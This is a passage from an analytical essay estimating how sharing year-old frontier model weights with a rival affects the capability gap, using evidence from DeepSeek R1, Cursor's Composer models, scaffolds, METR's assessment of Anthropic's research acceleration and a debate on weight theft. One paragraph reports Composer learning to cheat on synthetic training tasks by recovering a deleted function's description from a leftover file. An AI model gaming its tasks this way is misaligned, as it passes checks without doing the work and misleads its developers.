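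The further training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The software developer Simon Willison quotes 2.788 million chip hours and $5.576 million for V3, or $2 per chip hour. At that price, R1 took about 147,000 chip hours, roughly 5% of what V3 took. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that the main run lasted 80 hours on 512 chips, or about 41,000 chip hours. The remaining hours were presumably used in earlier stages of the project.

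Neither figure is a full budget. Outside estimates of V3's cost run from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The interval of less than a month is also misleading. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek had already built a version of R1 on the older V2.5 and used it to help train V3. V3's scores therefore already reflected some of R1's ability, so the true gain from V3's base was probably larger than these scores show.

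### OpenAI's use of older bases

OpenAI seems to have relied on further training for most of two years. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, claimed that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pre-training run for a widely deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-4.5 is a partial exception, since OpenAI pre-trained it on a very large scale but offered it only briefly. OpenAI's next fully retrained base model was GPT-5.5, in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*.

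GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 all came out between those two. OpenAI hasn't published which base model each one used, and both accounts are consistent with smaller pre-training runs in between. The company went a long time without a completely new large base model, but it isn't clear that a single one supported the whole series.

The gains in that time were large. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, OpenAI reported 62.2% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 75.1% for GPT-5.4 three months later. GPT-5.5, with its new base, reached 82.7%. OpenAI also did not fall far behind in the meantime. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a month earlier.

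Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training having become a much better use of compute. In its illustration, $2 million of the new post-training on a $20 million base model gives the same performance as $2 million of the old kind on a $200 million base model. But OpenAI could not keep adding more post-training, because that would have required more task data and more experiments than it had time for. A recipient of a shared model would face the same constraints with fewer chips.

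### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor's models are the closest published parallel to this route, because the company took another developer's finished weights and kept training them. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 at the end of January 2026. About seven weeks later, Cursor released Composer 2, and Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's confirmation that it was built on K2.5. Composer 2.5, built on the same weights, followed on 18 May.

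| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's scaffold | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.4, in Cursor's scaffold | 76.8 | 66.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.5 | 69.4 |

SWE-bench Multilingual measures how well a model fixes reported problems in real software projects. The scores for Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7 come from Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, and the others come from the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

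In March, Composer 2 was level with GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench and with Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which put it about three to four months behind the best models. On Cursor's own test, drawn from its engineers' work, it scored 61.3, up from 36.0 for K2.5 and behind only GPT-5.4, at 63.9. This test is the weakest evidence of the three, since Cursor trained the model on the same kind of work. By May, Composer 2.5 was almost level with Opus 4.7, although GPT-5.5 was well ahead on Terminal-Bench when run in OpenAI's scaffold. Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third among coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

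OpenAI's progress over the same winter can be used to convert these points into months. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, its Terminal-Bench score rose by about 2 points a month in Cursor's scaffold and 4.3 in OpenAI's own. At those rates, the 22 points between K2.5 and Composer 2.5 equal between 5 and 11 months of frontier progress. The 14.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual equal about 5 months. Cursor made these gains in less than four calendar months, but only in programming.

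*Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports a Cursor executive's statement that only about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the base. Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used on the base. For Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85%, nearly six times the base. A year earlier, R1's further training took 5% of its base's compute, so this kind of improvement now takes much more compute.

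### Scaffolds with the model held fixed

A scaffold can change a score as much as months of training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the day it launched in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard scaffold, which it uses to compare developers, and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long session.

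Cursor's report has the same effect on ordinary programming work:

| Model | Terminal-Bench in Cursor's scaffold | Developer's own result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.5 | 75.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.5 | 62.2 |
| GLM-5 | 59.6 | 56.2 |

Part of the difference for OpenAI's models comes from its safety filters rather than the scaffold. The filters refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor counted these as failures. On a test of about 90 tasks, this could explain five or six points of GPT-5.4's gap and three of GPT-5.3 Codex's. GPT-5.3 Codex still differs by about nine points, while GLM-5 did better in Cursor's scaffold than in its developer's.

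Building a scaffold takes hardly any data or chips, but it does take engineers who understand both the task and how the model behaves. Running the model with a scaffold can take much more compute. Davidson and colleagues found that an agent that searched through many possible solutions had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test but took about 80 times as much compute to run. A recipient with a sixteenth of the leader's chips could use such an agent for a few important problems but not for everyday work.

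These gains often don't carry over to other work because a scaffold supplies one particular thing that the model lacks. Better memory management helps a model that loses track of long puzzles, but not one that doesn't know enough chemistry. Retries are also limited, because they work best when a program can recognise a correct answer. If a model solves a problem one time in five, ten attempts with such a program succeed 89% of the time. Without one, picking one of the ten answers at random succeeds only 20% of the time. Programming tests come with such a program, but most office work and most research don't.

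Developers also train models to suit their own scaffolds. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same software that its customers use. In that software, K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual than Moonshot had reported. An old model may therefore do badly in a scaffold made for newer ones until the recipient retrains it. The leader can also put its current model in the same scaffold, so this improvement makes the recipient more capable but doesn't necessarily narrow the gap.

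### How much the leader leaves to gain

The leader will already have made the improvements that take the least compute before sharing the model. Epoch AI says that until recently most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. If pre-training takes 100 units and post-training takes one, multiplying post-training by ten adds only 9% to the total. A second tenfold increase makes the two stages equal, and a third multiplies the total by more than five. Epoch concluded in September 2025 that such growth couldn't last much more than a year.

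The remaining gain depends on whether a major new method appeared between when the leader built the model and when the recipient got it. With a twelve-month lag, a recipient would have received the original GPT-4o in May 2025, four months after DeepSeek published its method for reasoning training. Applying that method could have given it 7 to 11 months of progress in maths, by the rates above. A model from 2026 has already had extensive reasoning training, so its recipient would gain that much only if another equally important method appeared during the lag.

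Further training can also stop improving a base model when its practice problems become too easy. Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its problems during training, so Cursor had to keep making harder ones. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, a model deleted a feature from a working program and Composer had to rebuild it. Composer learned to cheat on some of these tasks, for example by recovering a deleted function's description from a leftover file.

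Even so, K2.5 hadn't obviously stopped benefiting from further training. Counting the base as one unit of compute, Composer 2 used about four units in total and Composer 2.5 nearly seven. Terminal-Bench scores rose about 7 points per doubling of total compute from K2.5 to Composer 2, and about 10 from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5. Cursor also improved its methods between the two Composer models, so this isn't a clean test, but it gives no sign that a base with a trillion weights stops improving after further training with nearly six times its original compute.

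Cursor nevertheless chose to train its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The model would be about as large as the leading American ones and use ten to twenty times as much compute as earlier Cursor models, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model*. In July the two companies intended it to compete with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Constantin (2026), *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*. Cursor and OpenAI both moved to new base models after a long run of further training, and one likely reason is the older models' limited knowledge. On Cursor's test of facts about programming libraries, K2.5 scored 83.2%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5.4. Reinforcement learning improves how a model uses what it knows but adds relatively few facts, and a small model has less room for them.

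A larger shared model isn't always better for the recipient, because each attempt during reinforcement learning takes more compute. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* argues that if OpenAI wanted to spend 90% of a training budget on post-training, it would have to start from a smaller base model than GPT-4.5. A recipient with few chips might do more with the leader's medium-sized model than with its largest.

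The most important limit is that the recipient could use its new methods on its own base model. Suppose the shared model scores S, the recipient's best base scores O, and the same further training would add G points to either. The recipient can reach the larger of S + G and O + G with sharing, and O + G without it. The benefit of sharing is therefore S − O if the shared model is better and zero otherwise, however large G is. In the April 2026 example, a recipient would do better to start further training from Kimi K2.6 than from o3. Cursor chose its base this way, comparing K2.5 with GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and it ignored their scores as coding agents because later training changes those so much.

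The recipient may also save compute if the shared model is as good as the base model it would have trained. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and would otherwise use half for pre-training. If it uses all 100 for reinforcement learning instead, the finished model has had 150 units of training rather than 100, a gain of one to two months at the rates above. This saving disappears if an equally good open-weight model is available, as one was for Cursor.

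### A model from before or after post-training

DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, before post-training, while Cursor apparently started from the finished K2.5. Both approaches worked. A recipient that starts from the base model can train it as it likes, with no earlier post-training to undo. A recipient that starts from the finished model gets whatever the model learned in the leader's task environments, and can still replace that training in its chosen field, as Cursor did.

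By the SemiAnalysis estimate given earlier, a model shared before post-training would have contained about 93% of the training compute in early 2024 but would contain only about 11% in late 2026. On that estimate, a leader that withholds post-training now withholds most of the compute. The estimate covers all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models together, so the share for any one model could be quite different.

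How much an unfinished model slows the recipient depends on how well the recipient can do its own reinforcement learning. A laboratory like DeepSeek could rebuild the programming and maths skills in a few months, since it can make checkable tasks for itself. It would have more trouble in fields where the leader paid experts to write and grade the exercises. For a laboratory without a working reinforcement-learning system, an unfinished model from 2026 might be less useful than a finished one from 2025.

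### How many months this route adds

A strong laboratory that receives a finished model might gain two to six frontier months of general ability from further training and better scaffolds, and five to ten in a field with automatic checks, such as programming. The higher range is based on Cursor's gains on public tests. The lower range is based on a guess that about half of such a gain carries over to general ability. The work would take three to six calendar months if the laboratory already had the task environments and training system, and perhaps a year if it had to build them first.

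The leader keeps advancing while the recipient improves the shared model. Suppose the model is twelve months old when it arrives, and the recipient spends four months improving it by the equivalent of four months of frontier progress. The gap is then twelve months, compared with sixteen if the recipient had only run the model. In programming, an eight-month gain would reduce the gap to eight months. These gains are measured from the shared model as it arrived, and a recipient that already had an equally good base could have made them without sharing.

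This is weak evidence for a forecast. It comes mainly from one company, which worked in one field and reported most of its own scores. K2.5 was also less than two months old when Cursor released Composer 2, so it lacked few new methods. Nobody seems to have published a test of how far current methods can bring a year-old frontier model up to date.

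## The shared model as a research assistant

A recipient can also use the older model as an assistant in its other research, including work on models not derived from it. Training on the older model's answers mostly stops helping once the recipient's own model answers equally well, but the assistant still saves researchers time. Stafford and Trager's account of a lagged bargain omits this gain.

### Why faster coding speeds up research less

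An AI researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, waits for chips, runs the experiment and studies the result. A model can help at every stage. It can write and debug code, monitor a long run overnight and restart it after a failure, summarise results and propose the next experiment. Choosing which ideas to test on scarce chips is harder to delegate, because a bad choice may not become clear until after weeks of computing.

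Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half of it work by people and half of it waiting for experiments. If a model makes the people's part ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half weeks, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. In general,

S = 1 / ((1 − w)/a + w)

where S is the speed of research compared with before, w is the share of time spent waiting for experiments, and a is the *labour gain*, or how many times faster people do their part. With w at one half, S stays below 2 however large a becomes.

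That is probably too strict, because people with more time can get more out of the same chips. They can try an idea at small scale first, catch a mistake before a long run or rewrite code so that it runs faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that allows for this:

S = a^0.55 × c^0.45

Here c is how many times more compute the team has for research. With a tenfold labour gain and the same chips, S is 3.5, and there is no ceiling on S. Tadepalli offers this as one way to model research and says his conclusions don't depend on the exact equation.

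Research also produces only part of AI progress, since the rest comes from larger training runs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster methods must improve for a developer to double its overall pace. Suppose capability has been growing by two units a year, one from better methods and one from more training compute. To reach four units while compute still adds one, methods have to add three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, so the labour gain has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. She puts that gain at 4 to 9, allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises her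 guess for today to about 10.

### Trials with programmers

METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the most careful early test. In the first half of 2025 it paid 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or barred on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by about 20%.

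METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a larger version of the trial, which METR had run since August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though the uncertainty ranges for both estimates ran from a clear saving to a 9% slowdown. Many participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helps most. METR judged that the true gain was likely larger and began redesigning the experiment.

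With a twelve-month lag, a recipient would have received the models of early 2025 in early 2026. This evidence suggests that those models would have helped its best programmers little.

Benchmarks also overstate coding models' abilities. According to one entry in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing solutions that recent AI agents write for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

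### The companies' own figures

Most of the evidence since then comes from the developers themselves.

| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
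| "Automated research intern" | Reached in September 2026 | OpenAI, by its own measurements |
| Staff's productivity with Anthropic's newest internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Anthropic's staff, in informal polls |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The first figure is the least useful as a measure of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that it still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. His argument depends on standard economic assumptions about how coding combines with other work. If coding were a third of a researcher's work in a formula like Greenblatt's,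 eight times as much code would double the output.

In Anthropic's index, Claude "leads" a piece of work when it does most of the work under human supervision. The share of work it leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. That is a large rise, but it measures who does the work, not how much faster the work gets done. OpenAI defines its research intern as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

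### METR's look inside Anthropic

The closest thing to an outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, staffing and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

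The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the analysis. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different treatments of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that tasks with easily checked answers may exaggerate real improvement. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could also fit a steady pace with one jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models.

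METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the exact causes could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This matters to a recipient of model weights, who wouldn't also receive what Anthropic has learned about organising research around its models.

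The staff polls deserve little weight. METR called them very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR's 2025 trial justifies that caution. Still, 12 is close to the labour gain that Cotra calculates from the overall pace, though both figures are rough.

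Tadepalli disputes the 80%. A company whose researchers have become faster has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and METR's point about training compute doesn't rule that out. Suppose AI triples research labour and research compute also triples. Greenblatt's formula then gives a threefold speedup, compared with 1.8 times from the extra labour alone, so AI would account for about 40% of the extra speed. Tadepalli puts AI's actual share under 50%. If he is right, more than half of Anthropic's gain came from something that a shared model can't supply.

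Other METR work suggests that the effect is growing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are also getting better at AI research, and that their research abilities are becoming harder to measure.

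### Whether the gains feed themselves

In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discussed a paper that models whether these gains could become self-sustaining. If better methods let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, research goes about 1.46 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. Progress then keeps accelerating without more chips or staff if the next improvement of the same size takes less than 1.46 times as much research as the last one. If it takes more, the acceleration fades. It fades sooner under the strict waiting formula, because extra researchers soon spend all their time waiting.

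Nobody has measured that threshold well enough to settle the matter. METR saw no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data for the next twelve months, but it isn't confident in this because its view of them changed several times during the assessment. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding gains leads to superintelligence within a year. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so even close observers had misjudged the pace.

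If progress does accelerate, the assistant the recipient gets may be much worse than the one the leader is using.

### An old assistant against a new one

The gap between the leader and the recipient depends on how much of the leader's speed-up an older model gives the recipient. The leader's speed-up alone doesn't show whether the gap would hold, because both sides would speed up if they had equally good assistants.

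No published experiment compares research teams that use models a year apart. The nearest substitute is what Anthropic's staff said about successive models. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, reported an average gain of a little over 3. The 12 for the newest internal model is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These surveys asked different groups in different ways, so only the rough proportions are worth using:

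| Assistant | Labour gain, by staff's own estimate | Research speed if half the time is waiting | Research speed by Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Newest internal model, October 2026 | 12 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

The shortage of chips helps the recipient in one respect. If experiments have to wait for chips, the best assistant can't do much more than a decent one, and the model from eleven months earlier gives the recipient about 60% of the speedup the leader gets from its own. If people can make up for missing chips with better planning and analysis, the older model gives less than 30%. So a leader that gains little from each new assistant should expect the old one to help its rival nearly as much.

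An old model is also good enough for routine work. Once a model reliably writes the code for a standard experiment, a better one saves little more time on it. A single generation makes a large difference when the new model can do work alone that the old one could only help with. Suppose one model automates 90% of research tasks and its successor automates 99%, and the automated tasks take almost no time. People then do a tenth of the work with the old model and a hundredth with the new one, so the labour gain rises from 10 to 100. By Greenblatt's formula, research would go 3.5 times as fast with the old model and 12.6 times as fast with the new one. Anthropic's index suggests that a change of this kind may be under way. A recipient using February's model in August would have had an assistant that led almost no research.

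These figures still overstate what sharing would add, because the recipient already has assistants, either open-weight models or current American ones that it rents. In the April 2026 example, a recipient with Kimi K2.6 would have had no reason to do its research with o3. Banerjee makes the same point about theft in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, except for an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research, such as one that makes AI research five times as fast. Under an agreed lag, the recipient wouldn't get such a model until the lag had passed.

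The recipient also has to run the assistant on its own chips. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, guesses that AI companies put about 10,000 times as much compute behind their models as outside users do. A recipient with few chips can't match this, and running assistants leaves it fewer chips for experiments. If assistants took a quarter of its research chips, Greenblatt's formula implies that the rest of its research would go about 12% slower, so a speed of 1.8 would fall to 1.6.

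Anthropic's pace rose by 90%. If AI caused 50% to 80% of that increase, and a year-old model gives 30% to 60% of the gain that came from AI, the older model would make a strong laboratory's overall progress roughly 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast. This assumes that the laboratory had no other assistant and could run the model as widely as Anthropic does. If the laboratory already used a good open-weight model, the gain from a year-old model would be close to zero.

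### Should a rival have the same model?

Trevor Levin, Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt, who write about AI risk, have argued over this online. They were discussing the theft of a leader's current model, which means a lag of zero, and one much more capable than today's models.

Levin thought it very important to prevent the theft of such a model, because otherwise several competitors would rush to automate research at once, each afraid to slow down. Habryka doubted this. He thought racing gets worse when one side fears that the other has a decisive model and can't check, and he guessed that the best arrangement might be for major nations to have access to each other's models. He compared this to nuclear arms, where two sides that each see a 30% chance that the other is far ahead will keep building warheads in response to each other. They can stop if each can count the other's warheads.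 He added that a developer has less reason to rush if its rivals can catch up almost immediately, though he considered this the smaller benefit.

Greenblatt thought the real choice was about when strong security arrives, whereas Habryka had contrasted security with no security. In Greenblatt's example, an American laboratory with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times as fast, and China steals it at once. The American government then secures the laboratory, but it races to build later models because it has to stay ahead of a much faster China. Had the security come earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead, a better negotiating position and probably more time before much more powerful systems. Habryka replied that protecting weights from a determined state would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security, and he didn't expect it to happen.

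Levin's best answer to the warhead comparison was that having a rival's model gives you its abilities and helps you build the next one, whereas counting a rival's warheads doesn't give you any, and having warheads barely helps you make more. Habryka accepted this as an important argument against spreading such models, but he still thought that compute would probably matter more than weights, which would bring AI closer to the nuclear case.

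A year-old model would do little for Habryka's purpose, because the rival would learn what the leader had a year ago but would still have to guess what the leader has now. It would also cause less of the harm Levin feared if newer models are much better at research.

### Levin's example, recomputed

In Levin's numerical example, a leader has a model that automates 90% of AI research. At full speed, that model would take four months to build a much better one, which would take another four to build something close to superintelligence. The leader's 80% range for each step is 2 to 8 months. Its rival knows less and would put the range at 1 to 16 months. The rival has a fifth of the leader's compute, so each step takes it 20 months.

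According to Levin, if the rival has the leader's weights, the leader can safely count on 5 months, because it thinks the rival might need anywhere from 5 to 80. Without the weights, the rival would first need 12 to 24 months to build a comparable model, so the leader would have at least 17 months (12 + 5). In that time, the leader could spend more than half its compute on safety and negotiate with the rival.

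The ranges don't quite work. The 5 to 80 months are for one step, and the rival has to take two. They also seem to belong to the other side. Multiplying the leader's range of 2 to 8 by five gives 10 to 40 months, while the rival's range of 1 to 16 becomes 5 to 80, but Levin gives each side the other's result. He may have meant that each side knows its own programme best. His word "symmetrically" suggests this, but then he should not have described the rival as simply less informed. The safe time changes a lot with the reading:

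| Assumption | Safe months if the rival has the weights | Safe months if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Levin's figures: one step, 5 to 80 months | 5 | 17 |
| Two steps, 5 to 80 months each | 10 | 22 |
| Two steps, 10 to 40 months each | 20 | 32 |
| Central estimates | 40 | 58 |

Sharing the weights shortens the leader's lead by 12 months in the first three rows and by 18 in the last, which is the time the rival would have needed to build a comparable model itself. The leader needs about 8 months at full speed, so Levin's 5 months would be alarmingly short, while 10 would leave about 2 months to spare and 40 would leave about 32.

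Comparing the rival's fastest case with the leader's typical one also exaggerates the danger. If a step is quick for the rival, it is also quick for the leader, which has five times the compute. On Levin's assumptions, the leader always finishes in a fifth of the rival's time, so it could use nearly four-fifths of its compute for safety and still finish first. Sharing the weights removes the leader's head start, so it stays ahead only because it has more chips.

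However, a rival with a fifth of the compute may not be five times slower. While people still do a good part of the work, the rival may have as many researchers as the leader, and equally able ones. Under Greenblatt's formula, a rival with equal labour and a fifth of the chips would work at 48% of the leader's speed, so each step would take a little over 8 months and both steps about 16. The leader could then slow down only by half before losing its place. Once AI does nearly all the work, the number of AI researchers also depends on chips, and Levin's factor of five is about right. A model that automates 90% of the work falls somewhere in between.

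A twelve-month agreed lag changes the example considerably. At full speed, the leader would have finished both steps four months before the handover. The rival would receive the weights in month 12. Building its own version might typically have taken until month 18, so sharing would save it six months in that case and none in its fastest. The danger returns if the leader pauses for a year to work on safety, because the year-old model would still be its best and the agreement would give the rival a frontier model.

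### Opening current models to rivals

A 2026 proposal called *internal model transparency* uses the same fact to argue for sharing. As soon as a company started using a model internally, it would have to give researchers at rival companies hosted access to it, rather than the weights. The proposal covers American companies at first and could later extend to China.

According to the proposal, companies automate research because it gives them better tools than their competitors. In its example, Google DeepMind has an excellent model for science and a mediocre one for programming, while Anthropic is strong in programming. Anthropic can use its programming model to build a science model that beats DeepMind's. If DeepMind could also use that programming model, it could combine it with its own better scientific data and stay ahead. Companies would then gain less from automating research, and some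 would leave it to others and spend their money elsewhere. Anthropic's behaviour suggests that the advantage is real. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI's staff were using Claude Code, its programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5.

The author also expects rivals and outside evaluators to find dangers in internal models sooner, and expects it to be harder for one company to gain a runaway lead with the most powerful model. Checking compliance would only require comparing the access a company gives others with what its own staff use, which is easier than monitoring data centres. A company could still get round the rule by serving rivals a weakened version or charging them an absurd price.

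The author admits that the proposal would probably speed up overall AI progress in the short term by letting lagging companies back into the race, and that a slowdown is easier to arrange among fewer companies. Companies would also keep building strong programming models because customers pay for them. The first admission is the most serious because an American company with nearly as many chips as the leader would catch up almost immediately, whereas Levin's rival has a fifth of the compute.

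A lagged version would weaken both effects. Rivals would speed up less, and the leader would still gain from automating research because it would have its newest assistant to itself during the lag. How much it would gain depends on the same unsettled point about chips. If a year-old assistant gives rivals 60% of the leader's speed-up, being first is worth much less than before, but if it gives them under 30%, most of the reason to race remains.

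## Calculating the gap that remains

The estimate needs four numbers. B is the gap without sharing, L is the agreed lag, a is the number of calendar months the recipient spends improving a shared model, and g is the number of frontier months that this work adds. When the recipient finishes, it can choose among three models, and its gap is that of the best one:

gap = the smallest of B, L and L + a − g

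B is the gap between the leader and the best model the recipient could have built or downloaded anyway. L is the gap between the leader and the newest shared model, assuming one has just arrived. The last term is the gap for the improved model, which was L months behind on arrival and fell another a months behind as the leader advanced during the recipient's work, but that work made up g months. Improving the model therefore brings the recipient closer than the agreed lag only if the work adds more months of frontier progress than the number of calendar months it takes.

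*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* similarly describes how Chinese developers can be months behind, even if their research is no weaker, because they face a predictable wait for access and then need time to train and test. The training and testing time is hard to avoid. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that immediately knew how to reproduce a rival's new method would need perhaps three months for the training run.

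The numbers in these three examples are illustrations:

| Example | B | L | a | g | L + a − g | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast improvement | 7 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Long lag | 7 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Slow improvement | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

In the first example, the recipient gains four months of progress from two months of work, so it ends up two months closer to the leader than the agreed lag. In the second, the same work still leaves the shared model worse than what the recipient already had, so sharing changes nothing. In the third, the leader advances three months while the recipient gains one. The lag stays at six months, and the recipient would have done better to wait for the next handover.

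### Putting in the evidence

The best estimate of B for mid-2026 was six to eight months, though opinions at the time ranged more widely. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months in June, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it. B might be about 13 months if Chinese developers could no longer follow American ones closely. The evidence on further training suggests that a strong laboratory could gain two to six frontier months of general ability in three to six calendar months.

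| B | L | Slow work (a = 6, g = 2) | Middling work (a = 4, g = 4) | Fast work (a = 3, g = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 13 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 13 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 |

With a twelve-month lag, B matters most. Raising it from 7 to 13 widens the remaining gap by two to five months, while the quality of the recipient's work makes no difference at B = 7 and changes the gap by at most three months at B = 13. With a six-month lag, B makes no difference, and the gap depends on L and on whether the work is fast. Slow work never widens the gap beyond L, because the recipient can discard it.

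When the lag L is longer than B, sharing helps only if g − a is greater than L − B. If the lag is twelve months and B is seven, the work would have to add over five months more than it took. With the most optimistic figures in the table, that difference is three months.

The agreed lag and the estimate of B have to start from the same date. If the agreed lag runs from first internal use, B should include the two months that ChinaTalk adds for models held back, raising it from 7 to 9 months. Fast work on a 12-month-old model would then leave a gap of 9 months, the same as the recipient would have had anyway.

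### Mistakes in combining the inputs

The highest estimates of g come from programming, where a recipient might gain five to ten frontier months. If it gains ten months in three months of work, a twelve-month lag becomes 12 + 3 − 10 = 5 months, which looks better than a B of 7. But a laboratory that good at programming could do the same with an open-weight model, as Cursor did, and would already be only about four months behind in that field. B, a and g must therefore all describe the same kind of ability. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* similarly argues that distillation helps most with abilities for which the developer has no full training pipeline of its own.

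The calculation can also count gains from distillation and further training twice. Suppose L is 6 and the recipient gains four months of progress from four months of further training, so the gap stays at six. Adding the Institute for Progress's 6.5 months for distillation would give 6 + 4 − 10.5 = −0.5, putting the recipient half a month ahead of the leader. But a recipient that first distils the shared model into a new one mostly recovers abilities the shared model already had. The large gains come from the reinforcement learning afterwards, according to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, and g already includes them.

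The 6.5 months also comes from copying current American models, so B already includes it, which is part of why B is about 7 rather than 13.

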